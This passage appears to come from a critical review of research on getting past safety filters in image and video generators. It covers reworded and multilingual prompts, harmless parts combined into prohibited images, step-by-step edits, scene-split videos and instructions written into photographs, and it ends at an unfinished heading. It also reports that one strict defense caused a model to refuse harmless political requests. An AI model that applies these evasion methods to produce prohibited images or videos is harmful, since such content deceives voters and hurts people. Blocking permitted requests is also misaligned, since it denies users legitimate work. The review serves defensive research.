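In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a larger set of test prompts and directly compare several kinds of rewording. They read the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies and drew up six risk categories with 14 subcategories. The categories are pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. They collected 12,251 prompts and kept 6,432 after removing near-duplicates and prompts that failed to produce the intended content.

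The study measures the risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one of two images shows the prohibited content. A small AI model judges each prompt's images using a description of what to look for in them. It recognized 91.8% of risky images, which is good recall, but that figure doesn't show how often it would flag acceptable ones.

With the original prompts, an unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a risk ratio of 79% on the full set. A keyword filter cut this to 11.9%. A text classifier cut it to about 25%, based on the average of the published subcategory figures (the paper gives an average of 17%, which doesn't match them). Combining both prompt filters with two image filters cut it to 8.9%.

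The keyword filter did so well partly because the researchers built its word lists from the test prompts, whereas a provider has to write its blocklist before it knows what users will type. For most subcategories, the researchers took the 20 most frequent risky words, and for politicians, logos and cartoon characters they listed every name that appeared.

The researchers then took 50 prompts from each subcategory, 700 in all, and reworded them with five existing methods. MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt invent words, DACA describes the elements of a scene separately, and the other two use look-alikes and metaphors. The table gives the average risk ratios on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

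| Rewording method | Keyword filter | Text classifier | All four filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 19% | 0% |
| Invented words (MMA-Diffusion) | 64% | 23% | 5% |
| Invented words (SneakyPrompt) | 17% | 40% | 9% |
| Separate descriptions (DACA) | 10% | 27% | 3% |
| Look-alikes | 22% | 27% | 5% |
| Metaphors | 41% | 52% | 25% |

With the keyword filter, the risk ratio rose from 2% to between 10% and 64%. MMA-Diffusion did best against this filter because its invented words weren't on any list. It barely affected the text classifier, which works on the prompt's embedding, where the prohibited meaning was still detectable. Metaphors did best against the classifier and were the only method that often got past all four filters together.

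However, the starting figure of 2% is suspiciously low. The researchers say they chose the 700 prompts at random, but the keyword filter had let through 11.9% of the full set. A random sample with the same number from each subcategory should have produced about 83 successes, but this one produced about 17. Chance can't plausibly account for that, so the 700 prompts were probably easier for the filter to catch than the rest. The 41% and 64% are still increases over 11.9%, but the 10% for DACA is not.

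The result has two other limitations. Several members of the team had invented the metaphor method, which performed best overall. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, so it may draw a reworded scene less accurately than a current generator.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested eight open generators without filters. Their risk ratios ranged from 77% to 92%, and the more capable generators tended to be at the upper end. The researchers suggest that generators that follow instructions better also follow harmful ones better. But they had selected their prompts by checking which ones worked on two of the eight, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. This biases the ratios for those two upward, and Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest ratio.

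### Rewording without special software

Most of these methods use software to find wording that gets past the filter. In an April 2026 study, Mustafa and colleagues tested five strategies for doing this with prompts written by hand. Three present the content as art, as educational material or as part of a fashion or lifestyle scene. The fourth describes the subject as an object made of a harmless material, and the fifth places a threatening action in an innocent story.

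Changing the material worked best, scoring 74.47%, 73.6% and 66.9% when judged by three different detectors. The other four strategies scored between 36% and 63%. The best software-driven attack in the comparison, PLA-T5, scored between 84% and 90%, so handwritten prompts came fairly close. Some of the paper's averages over the three detectors are wrong. For the fashion strategy it gives 35.5%, but its own figures average 45.5%.

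This comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4 according to the paper's text, or 1.5 according to its table. Both versions came out in 2022, and neither has a modern language model checking requests. The 74.47% figure therefore comes from a system with much weaker defenses than a current commercial product.

Mustafa and colleagues also tried the strategies on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, with 150 attempts per strategy, and report success rates from 49% to 74%. There is little to support these figures. The paper doesn't identify the versions of the four products. It also doesn't give a success rate for plain requests, so readers can't tell how much the rewording contributed. Four of the 20 percentages can't result from 150 attempts, because they don't correspond to a whole number of successes.

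It is also unclear how many of the successes broke a provider's rules. A hyper-realistic statue or an anatomical poster may set off a nudity detector yet be allowed under the policy. The researchers acknowledge that the safety checkers they relied on may not match real policies or human judgment. The study does show that handwritten rewording works on an old generator with simple filters. Someone still needs to repeat the commercial tests with human judges and the providers' actual rules.

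### Political images of real people

A fake picture of a politician is useful as propaganda only if people recognize the politician. A reworded prompt therefore has to hide the person's identity from the filter while still conveying it to the generator, which is difficult. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, metaphors worked poorly for political figures, with risk ratios of 8% against the keyword filter and 20% against the text classifier.

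In *PC²*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for this problem and tried it on ChatGPT. They wrote 240 prompts about 36 public figures. About half paired the person with an object or gesture, such as an extremist flag, and the rest with a written slogan. They used the web interfaces of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which at the time all passed image requests to the same generator, gpt-image-1.

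ChatGPT refused all 240 requests when they were worded plainly. An attack that replaced names and symbols with descriptions and wrote different parts of the prompt in different languages succeeded for 86% of the prompts on GPT-4o, 68% on GPT-5 and 76% on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was therefore less strict than GPT-5, although it is newer. All three used the same generator, so the differences probably come from the chat models or the checks around them.

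These figures deserve more weight than most in this field because people judged the images. An image counted as a success only if the intended person was recognizable and the politically sensitive situation was still there. Five people labeled the images after practicing together, and they agreed closely in a trial on 20 images (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84). In the main test, though, only one person labeled each image. The researchers also sent a follow-up message when ChatGPT offered several interpretations instead of an image, so not every success came from a single prompt.

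Choi and colleagues argue that political harm usually lies in a combination. A president and a flag are each unremarkable, so the filter has to detect what the two mean together. When the descriptions are in different languages, the filter fails to connect them, but the generator still receives enough detail to draw both. Mixing languages wasn't enough by itself, since picking them at random gave a success rate of between 25% and 32%, depending on the model. The attack also didn't simply rely on languages that the models handle badly. Some that they translate almost perfectly appeared often in successful prompts, and some that they translate poorly never did.

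Older methods of rewording mostly failed. On the 121 prompts about objects and gestures, three of them scored 0%, 5% and 8% on GPT-4o, compared with 88% for the new attack. The two lowest-scoring methods hid the prohibited content from the filter by removing it from the picture. DACA, which scored 0%, turned the politician into an anonymous person. The look-alike method, which scored 5%, replaced an extremist flag with a symbol that resembled it but lacked its political meaning.

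Rewording also matters only when a filter would block the plain request. Google's Nano Banana Pro produced images for 77% of the plain requests, and the attack raised this only to 85%.

Choi and colleagues also tested defenses. Translating each prompt into the language most closely associated with its political subject cut the attack success rate to between 14% and 18%. On GPT-4o, 44 of the 240 prompts still got through. An image filter with written rules about political content then caught 16 of the resulting pictures, leaving 28 successes, or 11.7% of the prompts. The researchers had not adapted their prompts to these defenses, so an attacker who knew about the translation step might do better.

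A strict instruction to the chat model stopped every attempt, but in some cases the model then also refused every harmless political request in the test, according to *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, Help Net Security's news report on the study.

### Whether language-model filters solve the problem

Many of the failures so far involve blocklists and small classifiers, which providers no longer rely on alone. A filter built on a language model can interpret a whole request, so it might recognize a euphemism much as a person would. OpenAI's safety reasoning model works this way.

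The look-alike study offers some early support for this view. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to say whether prompts were harmful. It missed 12.2% of the original prompts and 43.8% of the reworded ones. Rewording made detection harder, but GPT-4o still flagged more than half of the prompts designed to look innocent. Nobody checked whether each reworded prompt still asked for something prohibited, so some of those it missed may have become harmless.

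Li and colleagues tried six rewording methods on both of their prompt filters, which allows a more direct comparison. The table shows the share of prompts each filter let through.

| Rewording method | Small classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 75% | 49% |
| Look-alikes | 61% | 37% |
| Separate descriptions (DACA) | 34% | 59% |
| Invented words (SneakyPrompt) | 33% | 33% |
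| Paraphrases (U3-Attack) | 15% | 13% |
| Invented words (MMA-Diffusion) | 3% | 32% |

The language model was considerably better against look-alikes and against Li and colleagues' own method, but it was worse against DACA and much worse against MMA-Diffusion. This may be because MMA-Diffusion's prompts contain a lot of gibberish, which a classifier may flag as suspicious but a language model may treat as merely meaningless. DACA's prompts are long and describe each element innocently, so a model that judges prompts by their meaning may accept them.

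The two filters therefore have different weaknesses, and a provider could use both. No more than 3% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts would then get through, because the small classifier alone stops the other 97%. The limit would be 49% for the prompts of Li and colleagues, who prepared them against one public filter of each type. When they prepared prompts against only one type, the attack worked well on similar filters and poorly on the other type.

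The comparison doesn't include how many harmless prompts each filter would refuse. Any filter can catch more euphemisms if its owner lowers the threshold, so without that figure the table can't show whether the language model is a better filter or just stricter in some cases and more lenient in others.

The political study shows that reading for meaning helps but has limits. When the researchers described a politician in enough detail in English, ChatGPT identified the person and refused, which a blocklist could not have done. But it failed on most of the prompts that spread the description across languages, even though the chat models could read all of those languages. The translation defense, which also used a language model, stopped most of the attacks. So the models could recognize these requests, but the filters weren't making full use of that ability.

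The evidence suggests that language models make simple euphemisms less effective, especially misspellings and look-alikes. Older methods that depend on them now often produce a refusal or a harmless picture. But language models have not stopped attacks designed with them in mind. It is uncertain how well the newest filters work, because the public tests are already out of date. Choi and colleagues finished theirs in November 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the generator they used. Li and colleagues tested GPT-Image-2, but OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

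## Composition: harmless parts that make a prohibited whole

In a compositional attack, a user combines parts that are each permissible into a whole that isn't. Suppose a filter F checks two parts of a request, a and b, one at a time. The attack can succeed when

F(a) = allow and F(b) = allow, but the policy prohibits a combined with b

The filter may have judged both parts correctly. It fails because the policy applies to the combination, which it never checked.

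### Why separate checks can't catch it

Imagine a provider with a rule against images that could mislead voters, and a user who asks for a picture of a building with a sign on it. There are two buildings and two signs:

| | Sign reads "Vote here" | Sign reads "Closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Polling station | Permitted | Prohibited |
| Empty warehouse | Prohibited | Permitted |

A filter that checks the building and the sign separately can't enforce this rule. To permit the polling station with "Vote here" and the warehouse with "Closed", it must allow both the polling station and the word "Closed". It will then also permit the polling station with "Closed", which the policy prohibits. If the provider bans polling stations or the word "Closed" altogether, the filter will refuse a permitted picture.

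Giving each part a risk score and adding up the scores doesn't work either. Together, the two prohibited pictures contain each building and each sign once, and so do the two permitted ones, so both pairs have the same total score. No threshold can therefore separate the prohibited pictures from the permitted ones. The filter has to assess what the building and the sign mean in combination.

In a compositional attack, a filter can understand each part perfectly and still miss the prohibited meaning if it never considers the parts together. A euphemism attack hides the prohibited meaning in the wording of a single request, so a filter that understood the words better would catch it. Many real attacks use both methods. To obtain political images from ChatGPT, Choi and colleagues combined a public figure with an object or gesture and described each indirectly.

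Filters may check the words in a picture separately from the scene, each message in a conversation separately from the earlier ones, or each frame of a video separately from the rest.

### Innocent words in an innocent picture

Image generators can write words on signs, posters and clothing, and a harmless sentence can become hateful or dangerous when it appears next to a particular harmless scene. In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested how often generators produce such combinations. They used GPT-4 to write prompts that each asked for a scene and a sign, discarded any whose scene or words were unsafe alone, and kept the 1,400 they considered strongest. These covered hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography.

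They gave these prompts to nine generators and used GPT-4o to judge the images. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 68.2%, compared with 25.1% for the older DALL·E 2. The seven open generators ranged from 7.4% to 69.1%. But the two OpenAI figures count only images that got past OpenAI's filters. DALL·E 3 returned an image for 76.9% of the prompts, so about 52% of all prompts led to an unsafe image.

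The compositional attack tended to succeed more often on generators that spelled better, presumably because a sign that nobody can read adds nothing to the scene. DALL·E 3 spelled best of the nine, yet it wrote the whole sentence correctly in only 8.6% of its images. Some misspelled signs were still clear enough to make the image unsafe.

Liu and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-4o, on 482 images they had labeled by hand, half safe and half unsafe. It agreed with their labels on 75.7% of the safe images and 72.9% of the unsafe ones. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about 24% of the images from a generator that produced only safe ones. But it flagged only 7.4% of the images from Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion designed to avoid unsafe content, so its error rate must vary from one generator to another. This makes it hard to correct the ASRs for the judge's errors.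 Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the human labels on only 53.9% of the images, little better than guessing.

The researchers also tested whether filters could recognize the combinations. For each unsafe prompt, they made four safe ones by removing or replacing either the scene or the words, which gave 7,000 prompts in total. As in the polling station example, every unsafe prompt shares its parts with safe ones. Only a fifth of the prompts are unsafe, so a filter that lets everything through is right 80% of the time. Blocklists from two image services scored between 79% and 80%. OpenAI's moderation classifier did best but was barely more accurate than no filter, at 80.3% for hate speech and 80.2% for physical harm.

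Language models did worse by this measure. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, reached at most 71% accuracy, even with 14 worked examples. It could still be useful as a filter. A filter that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly refused a third of the safe ones would also score about 71%, while the filter that lets everything through scores 80% and catches nothing. Precision and recall would have been more informative, because accuracy alone can't distinguish a strict filter from a bad one.

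Classifiers that checked the finished images also did little better than chance. The best, Q16, beat the better of two trivial strategies (passing every image or blocking every image) by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the category. GPT-4o did better, perhaps because it could read the sign and see the scene at the same time, and because the researchers gave it detailed instructions for each category. Even so, it wrongly blocked a quarter of safe images, which would make it unusable as a commercial filter.

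These results are from 2024, and the filters providers use now can interpret much more. The study still shows that a filter can work well on text or pictures alone but miss almost all of what they mean together.

### Requests spread over several edits

Many image generators let users change a picture through a series of messages. A user can start with a harmless picture and make small changes until it breaks the policy, without ever describing the final result in one message.

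In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether services using OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would carry out a prohibited request split into a series of edits. They started with 150 requests in nine categories, including hate speech, violence and animal abuse. All four services refused these requests when worded plainly. The researchers then split each request into several alternative sequences of edits, 1,070 in total, and three people judged the results by majority vote.

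| Service | Sequences that succeeded | Requests with at least one success (sample of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 86% |
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 60% |

The rates in the right-hand column are higher because each request averaged about seven sequences. Wang and colleagues compare these rates with those of five simpler tricks, such as role play and emotional appeals, none of which worked on more than 14% of the requests. The comparison is uneven if each trick had only one try, but the success rates per sequence are also well above 14%. When the researchers spread some of the failed requests over more edits, more succeeded, as expected if each edit revealed less.

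There is some doubt about which requests the figures describe. An earlier version of the paper, *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step*, reports the same four human-judged rates for a smaller test of 776 sequences from 120 requests. Adding 294 sequences is unlikely to leave all four percentages unchanged to one decimal place, so the researchers may have updated the description of the test but not the results.

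The attack was also narrower than its name suggests. Only 19.3% of the prompts involved pictures without text, and the rest produced written slogans. An output filter that could read text in images would have had a good chance of catching those slogans. The attack's success is therefore better evidence that such a filter was missing or weak in 2024 than that the results were hard to recognize.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the safeguards checked the latest message but not the rest of the conversation, and checked the user's text more carefully than the picture the system was about to draw. Their proposed defense, Think-Twice Prompting, tells the chat model to describe the picture and decide whether it is safe before making it.

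The defense was tested on 40 attack sequences that had succeeded on all four services. Asking the model only to describe the picture blocked 3% and 0% of the attacks on the OpenAI models and about half of those on the Gemini models. Asking it to decide whether the picture was safe blocked 90% to 98%, and asking for both blocked 93% to 100%. The OpenAI models could evidently recognize unsafe pictures, but did so reliably only when asked to judge safety.

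Some of the Gemini attacks might have failed on a second try because these systems' answers vary. This variation is less likely to explain the result for GPT-4o, where all 40 attacks succeeded again when the model only had to describe the picture. The experiment tested only attacks, so it doesn't measure how many harmless requests the defense would refuse. The defense also adds a written description to every request, which the researchers acknowledge is inefficient.

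A later paper, *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025), examines attacks over several turns on image systems that remember earlier messages. Its test system, VisionFlow, reproduces three kinds of memory found in commercial products. A provider could remove the memory that lets the system join the parts together, but would also lose step-by-step editing. The paper also points out that attackers can surround a harmful request with innocent context and still get the answer they want from a text chatbot, but an image generator tends to draw the context too, which can change the picture so much that it no longer shows what they asked for.

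### When all the parts arrive together

If filters failed only because they did not retain earlier messages, they should do much better when a user supplies all the parts at once. Ye, Fan and colleagues tested this on current image editors in *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (October 2026). Each of their 766 test cases contained a photograph to edit, a short text identifying what to change, and a second picture indicating how to change it. Three people checked that the text and second picture together described the complete edit and that neither did so alone.

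This attack is also cross-modal, because part of the instruction is in a picture. It tests composition particularly clearly, since the researchers designed every case so that no part was complete on its own. They measured how often the editor accepted the request and how often it made the kind of harmful edit requested.

| Product | Requests not refused | Harmful edits made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 68.3% | 62.1% |
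| Nano Banana Pro | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 91.4% | 62.0% |

Ye and colleagues call the first figure the attack success rate, although it also counts requests that the editor accepted without making the harmful edit. Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro looks much less safe than GPT Image 2 by this measure, but equally safe by the second. Qwen's filters rarely refused, but the generator often failed to carry out the edit.

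AI models judged the edits after the researchers told them which kind of harm to look for. This probably helped the models understand what each edit was meant to show, but it may also have made them more likely to find harm. The figures aren't comparable with the much lower ones that Kharlapenko and colleagues obtained for GPT-Image-2, because the requests, categories and judges were all different.

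Acceptance rates varied widely between the ten risk categories. GPT Image 2 accepted 2% of the requests in one category and 100% in another, while Nano Banana Pro ranged from 6% to 100%. Since both products refused nearly everything in some categories, splitting a request doesn't always defeat their filters. The filters may recognize what the parts make together but apply the policy strictly only to certain subjects, or the uploaded photographs in those categories may have been enough on their own to trigger a refusal.

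The defense that Ye and colleagues propose resembles Think-Twice Prompting. A model infers the complete edit from all the inputs, and a safety check then judges that edit instead of the separate parts. The researchers report that this substantially increased the share of attacks refused. OpenAI's safety reasoning model for ChatGPT Images 2.5 likewise considers a photograph and the requested edit together. Ye and colleagues tested the product's predecessor, so their figures don't show how well the newer system works.

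### Harm that develops during a video

A video generator has to fill in what happens between the moments a prompt describes, so it can add something harmful that the user never wrote. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men having a heated argument in a parking lot. Nothing in that description breaks a rule, but a plausible continuation of the story may show the men starting to fight.

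Three recent studies tried to cause this kind of failure in commercial products. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces SceneSplit, an attack that divides a harmful story into scenes that look harmless separately. *Two Frames Matter* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) and *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describe attacks that specify only the beginning and end of a clip and rely on the generator to supply the harmful middle.

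All three took their test requests from T2VSafetyBench, a public collection of unsafe prompts for video generators. The table compares the ASR for the collection's own prompts with the ASR for each attack.

| Study | Products | Requests | Judge | ASR, original prompts | ASR, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Luma Ray2, Hailuo, Veo 2, Kling 1.0, Sora 2 | 220 | GPT-4o, scoring a set of frames from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as unsafe | 31–41% | 69–84% |
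| Chen and colleagues | Pixverse 5, Hailuo 02, Kling 2.1, Seedance 1.0 Pro | 700 | GPT-4o, with one flagged frame enough to make a video unsafe | 28–35% | 45–60% |
| Peng and colleagues | Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Seedance, Kling 1 | 700 | GPT-5, given one frame per second and the prompt | 33–39% | 60–70% |

The original prompts succeeded about a third of the time without any attack. The attacks raised the success rate to about 1.3 to 2.4 times that level, depending on the product.

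Part of the increase came from repeated attempts, because SceneSplit made up to 15 attempts at each request and the original prompts had one. With a single attempt, SceneSplit scored 42.7% on Veo 2, compared with 33.1% for the original prompts, and repeated attempts raised its score to 78.2%. On Hailuo, it scored 56.4% with one attempt, compared with 40.9% for the original prompts. Lee and colleagues also gave 15 attempts to RPG-RT, Cao and colleagues' attack for image generators. It scored 61.8% on Veo 2, so splitting the story into scenes still had an advantage when the number of attempts was equal.

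SceneSplit divides the story and uses milder language, and Lee and colleagues tested the two changes separately. With one attempt on Hailuo, division alone raised the success rate from 40.9% to 53.6%, while rewording alone raised it only to 42.7%. On Veo 2, division raised it from 33.1% to 37.7%, and rewording lowered it to 30.0%. Division therefore mattered more than rewording, although the improvement on Veo 2 was small.

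The two ingredients depended more on each other in *Two Frames Matter*. On a smaller sample of the requests, the full method averaged about 52% across the four products. It averaged 21% without the rewording and 15% without the emphasis on the beginning and end, both below the roughly 33% for the original prompts. Using only half of the method apparently either hid the request from the generator or left it visible to the filter, with no benefit to make up for it.

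### Measuring whether the whole is worse than its parts

Lee and colleagues also measured composition directly in a small experiment. They took five of their prompts, each with three scenes, and generated three videos for every selection of scenes. On average, a single scene produced 0.2 to 0.4 unsafe videos out of three, a pair of scenes produced 0.8 to 1.0, and all three scenes together produced 2.2.

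Over the five prompts, that means one or two unsafe videos out of 15 for each scene alone and 11 out of 15 for the three scenes together. If each scene independently added its own small chance of an unsafe video, the expected total would be only about four out of 15, so the scenes clearly affected one another. The videos also became more alike as the researchers added scenes, which supports their explanation that each scene narrows the range of stories the generator can produce. However, five prompts are very few, and the researchers chose them from their own attack.

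OpenAI's moderation classifier gives some idea of how a prompt filter would treat these requests. For violence, the original prompts averaged 0.35 and the individual scenes averaged 0.04. The complete sequence of scenes scored 0.22, so classifying the scenes together restored much of the lost score. For discrimination, classifying them together made no difference, since the individual scenes and the complete sequence both scored 0.03.

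Some of the scenes were not harmless. Those in the pornography category scored an average of 0.25, and at least one published example, about gore, contains a scene gruesome enough on its own to break most providers' rules. SceneSplit's overall success rate therefore includes some videos that a filter could have stopped by checking one scene properly.

The attacks worked badly when the video had to show a particular person or brand. Lee and colleagues found that splitting and rewording a description tends to lose the details that make someone recognizable. Peng and colleagues' attack had success rates between 16% and 36% for public figures and between 14% and 30% for copyright, far below its averages.

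### One attack, three success rates

SceneSplit's success rate on OpenAI's Sora 2 was 68.6% in tests by Lee and colleagues, 52.3% in tests by Peng and colleagues, and 93.3% in tests by Zou and colleagues.

Part of the difference between the first two comes from the choice of categories. Lee and colleagues left out public figures, copyright and a category called coherent context, and SceneSplit did relatively badly in all three when Peng and colleagues tested it. Counting only the 11 categories that both studies used raises Peng and colleagues' rate from 52.3% to 61.1%, which more than halves the gap. The remaining 7.5 percentage points could easily come from different judges, different prompt samples or changes to the product.

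The 93.3% is harder to explain, because Zou and colleagues also had far more success with plain requests. Their plain requests to Sora 2 succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 30.5% and 32.7% in the other two studies. For pornography, the rate was 96%, compared with 0% and 4%. For public figures, it was 92%, even though OpenAI had said at launch that Sora 2 would not make videos of them from text. Peng and colleagues found a rate of 2% for public figures.

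The AI judge is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Zou and colleagues also had three people label the videos, and by majority vote they rated 91.6% of the Sora 2 results unsafe, almost the same share as the AI judge did. Perhaps the researchers had access to a version with weaker filters, or used a broader definition of harm. Until someone explains the difference, their baseline for Sora 2 is not good evidence of how often the public product failed.

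### What one flagged frame does to the figures

A judge usually receives still frames taken at regular intervals rather than the whole video, so researchers need a rule for combining the frame ratings into one rating for the video. Chen and colleagues took a frame every half second from five-second clips and counted a clip as unsafe if the judge flagged any frame.

This rule increases false alarms in the same way as allowing several tries per prompt. A five-second clip has about 10 frames at this rate. If the judge's mistakes were independent across frames, wrongly flagging 2% of harmless frames would mean flagging about 18% of harmless clips, and a 5% error rate would mean flagging about 40%. For a clip twice as long, with 20 frames, the 2% error rate would mean flagging about 33%. The real figures are probably lower, because neighboring frames look alike and a judge that is right about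 one will usually be right about the next.

The rule can also miss violations. Something harmful may appear for less than half a second and fall between two frames. More importantly for composition, a series of frames can show something prohibited even if no single frame does. Zou and colleagues express this by defining two kinds of risk for a video with frames v₁ to v_T:

per-frame risk = the maximum of S(v_t) over all single frames

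sequence risk = the maximum of S′(v_t₁ … v_t₂) over all stretches of the video

S and S′ are 1 if the frame or stretch is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and a video is unsafe if either kind of risk is 1. Counting flagged frames measures only per-frame risk. It can reveal harmful pictures in the middle of a clip, which Chen and colleagues set out to test for, but not a harmful story made up of harmless pictures.

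The errors have opposite effects, so the 45% to 60% in *Two Frames Matter* could be too high or too low. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and recommend more human checking. Lee and colleagues and Peng and colleagues gave the judge a set of frames to consider together. This lets the judge detect a sequence, but it still doesn't see what happens between the frames. A provider whose output filter checks video by frames must also choose whether to judge them separately or together.

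### Predicting the video before making it

TrajShield, the defense that Zou and colleagues published in May 2026, tries to judge the likely course of the whole video from the prompt. A language model first separates the setting and characters from the action, then predicts the action's beginning, middle and end. For each stage, it estimates whether the scene is harmful in itself, whether it escalates from the previous stage, and whether the story is heading toward harm. Each estimate is a score, and TrajShield uses the highest of the three.

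If the score passes a threshold at any stage, TrajShield rewrites the action from that stage onward and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. For example, the argument in the parking lot might no longer become a fight. If no stage passes the threshold, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. TrajShield therefore replaces refusals with milder videos, much as prompt rewriting did in DALL·E 3.

The researchers tested TrajShield with six video generators: Pixverse 5.5, Hailuo 2.3, Kling 2.1, Seedance 1.5 Pro, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. One test used 50 prompts based on real-world unsafe videos from the SafeWatch collection. Without TrajShield, between 20% and 48% of these prompts led to unsafe videos, depending on the generator. With it, the rate fell below 6% on all six and to zero on Veo and Sora. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and even zero failures in 50 attempts is compatible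 with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

With TrajShield, the failure rate on 700 prompts from T2VSafetyBench fell from between 51% and 91% to between 16% and 21%. The size of that reduction depends on an unusually high baseline. On Kling 2.1, for example, 51% of the original prompts succeeded in this study but only 35% did in *Two Frames Matter*, although researchers from 360 AI Security Lab worked on both papers. The rate that remains with TrajShield is more useful than the reduction, and it means about one unsafe request in six still got through.

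TrajShield did much better than simpler defenses in the same test. On Pixverse, the failure rate was 62% with a keyword list, 46% with a text classifier, 31% with ordinary rewriting by a language model, and 16% with TrajShield. On Sora 2, it was 52% with ordinary rewriting and 21% with TrajShield. Ordinary rewriting achieved more than two thirds of TrajShield's reduction on Pixverse and a little over half on Sora 2.

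It is less clear that TrajShield does better because it predicts what will happen over time. Removing the part that looks for the stage at which the risk begins raised failures on Kling from 20% to 60% for gore and from 18% to 70% for disturbing content. But a single frame can show either kind of content, so that part may have helped simply by making the language model examine each request more thoroughly.

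TrajShield also reduced the success rate of SceneSplit and three other attacks to between about 6% and 21%. Those attacks all predate TrajShield, so their inventors could not have designed them to mislead its predictions. The predictions may also be wrong, since the language model is predicting a different model's output. Three stages are enough for a short clip, but the researchers warn that they may not capture a long or complicated one.

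The researchers measured the loss of quality on 300 harmless prompts about everyday activities. They scored how closely each video matched its prompt and how smoothly it ran. Both scores hardly changed, and the largest drop was in the match to the prompt on Veo, from 0.717 to 0.701. They give no figures for delay or price, although a language model must do extra processing on every request before the generator can start.

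The 300 everyday prompts are also an easy test, because few everyday activities look as if they might end badly. TrajShield is most likely to rewrite a prompt unnecessarily when the action escalates but the policy may allow it, as in a boxing match, a war film or a tense family drama. It could then change the ending of a permitted video without telling the user, and the everyday prompts don't show how often that would happen.

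## Cross-modal attacks: instructions in pictures and harm in sound

A cross-modal attack places the instruction or the harm in a medium that the filter doesn't check. At the input, a user can write a request inside an uploaded photograph, where a filter that checks only typed text won't find it. At the output, a user can type an unobjectionable description and receive a recording whose sound breaks the policy.

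Some cross-modal attacks are also compositional, such as the split edits that Ye and colleagues tested. But even a filter that perfectly interpreted all the words together would miss an instruction in a photograph if it received only the typed text.

### How a picture can carry an instruction

An image editor that has only a text encoder takes instructions from the typed words and treats the photograph as material to change. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that some newer editors, including Qwen-Image-Edit, use a vision-language model instead. This model reads the words and the photograph together, so it can also interpret writing, circles and arrows in the photograph. A user can circle one chair out of six and write "make this red" beside it, which is easier than describing the chair.

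The editor then accepts instructions through two channels, but a filter on the text box covers only one. If the user leaves the box empty, the filter has nothing to check.

A filter that checks uploads for prohibited scenes may not help. A photograph of an official document with a circle and a note on it shows nothing prohibited, because the harm comes from the edit requested in the note. To catch this kind of attack, a filter has to read the note, work out what it refers to and predict the result of the edit.

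### The same requests in words and in pictures

Hou and colleagues made 1,054 test images in 15 risk categories, including copyright tampering and evidence tampering. Each image contained its own harmful instruction, and the researchers submitted the images without typed text. For about a fifth of the images, they also typed the same requests, which shows how much difference the medium made.

The table gives two results for each commercial editor. One is the share of requests the editor did not refuse, which the researchers call the attack success rate. The other is the share of requests for which the editor produced a usable edit and the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored that edit at least 4 out of 5 for harm.

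| Editor | Not refused, typed | Not refused, in picture | Seriously harmful, typed | Seriously harmful, in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.8% | 84.4% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 88.8% | 96.1% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

Moving the instruction into the picture made the two stricter editors accept many more requests, but harm rose less than acceptance. On GPT Image 1.5, acceptance rose by 25 percentage points and seriously harmful edits by 12, so some of the extra accepted requests must have produced failed or mild edits.

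Qwen-Image-Edit and Seedream 4.5 accepted most of the typed requests, so putting the instructions in pictures added little. Their share of seriously harmful edits fell slightly because they sometimes misread the marks. Hiding an instruction in a picture therefore helps an attacker most when the text filter is reasonably good and the editing model can follow the marks.

Results on the full set also varied by category. GPT Image 1.5 accepted 95.7% of the requests for copyright tampering, and Nano Banana Pro accepted 41.3%. These products probably interpreted many of the requests correctly and enforced some rules more strictly than others, because an editor that couldn't read instructions in pictures would accept them about equally in every category.

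Gemini seems to have been a reliable judge overall. On a sample of 5% of the edited images, human evaluators rated 75.1% as seriously harmful and Gemini rated 75.0%. They may have disagreed about individual images, but the totals give no sign that Gemini overestimated the harm.

### Videos that start from a picture

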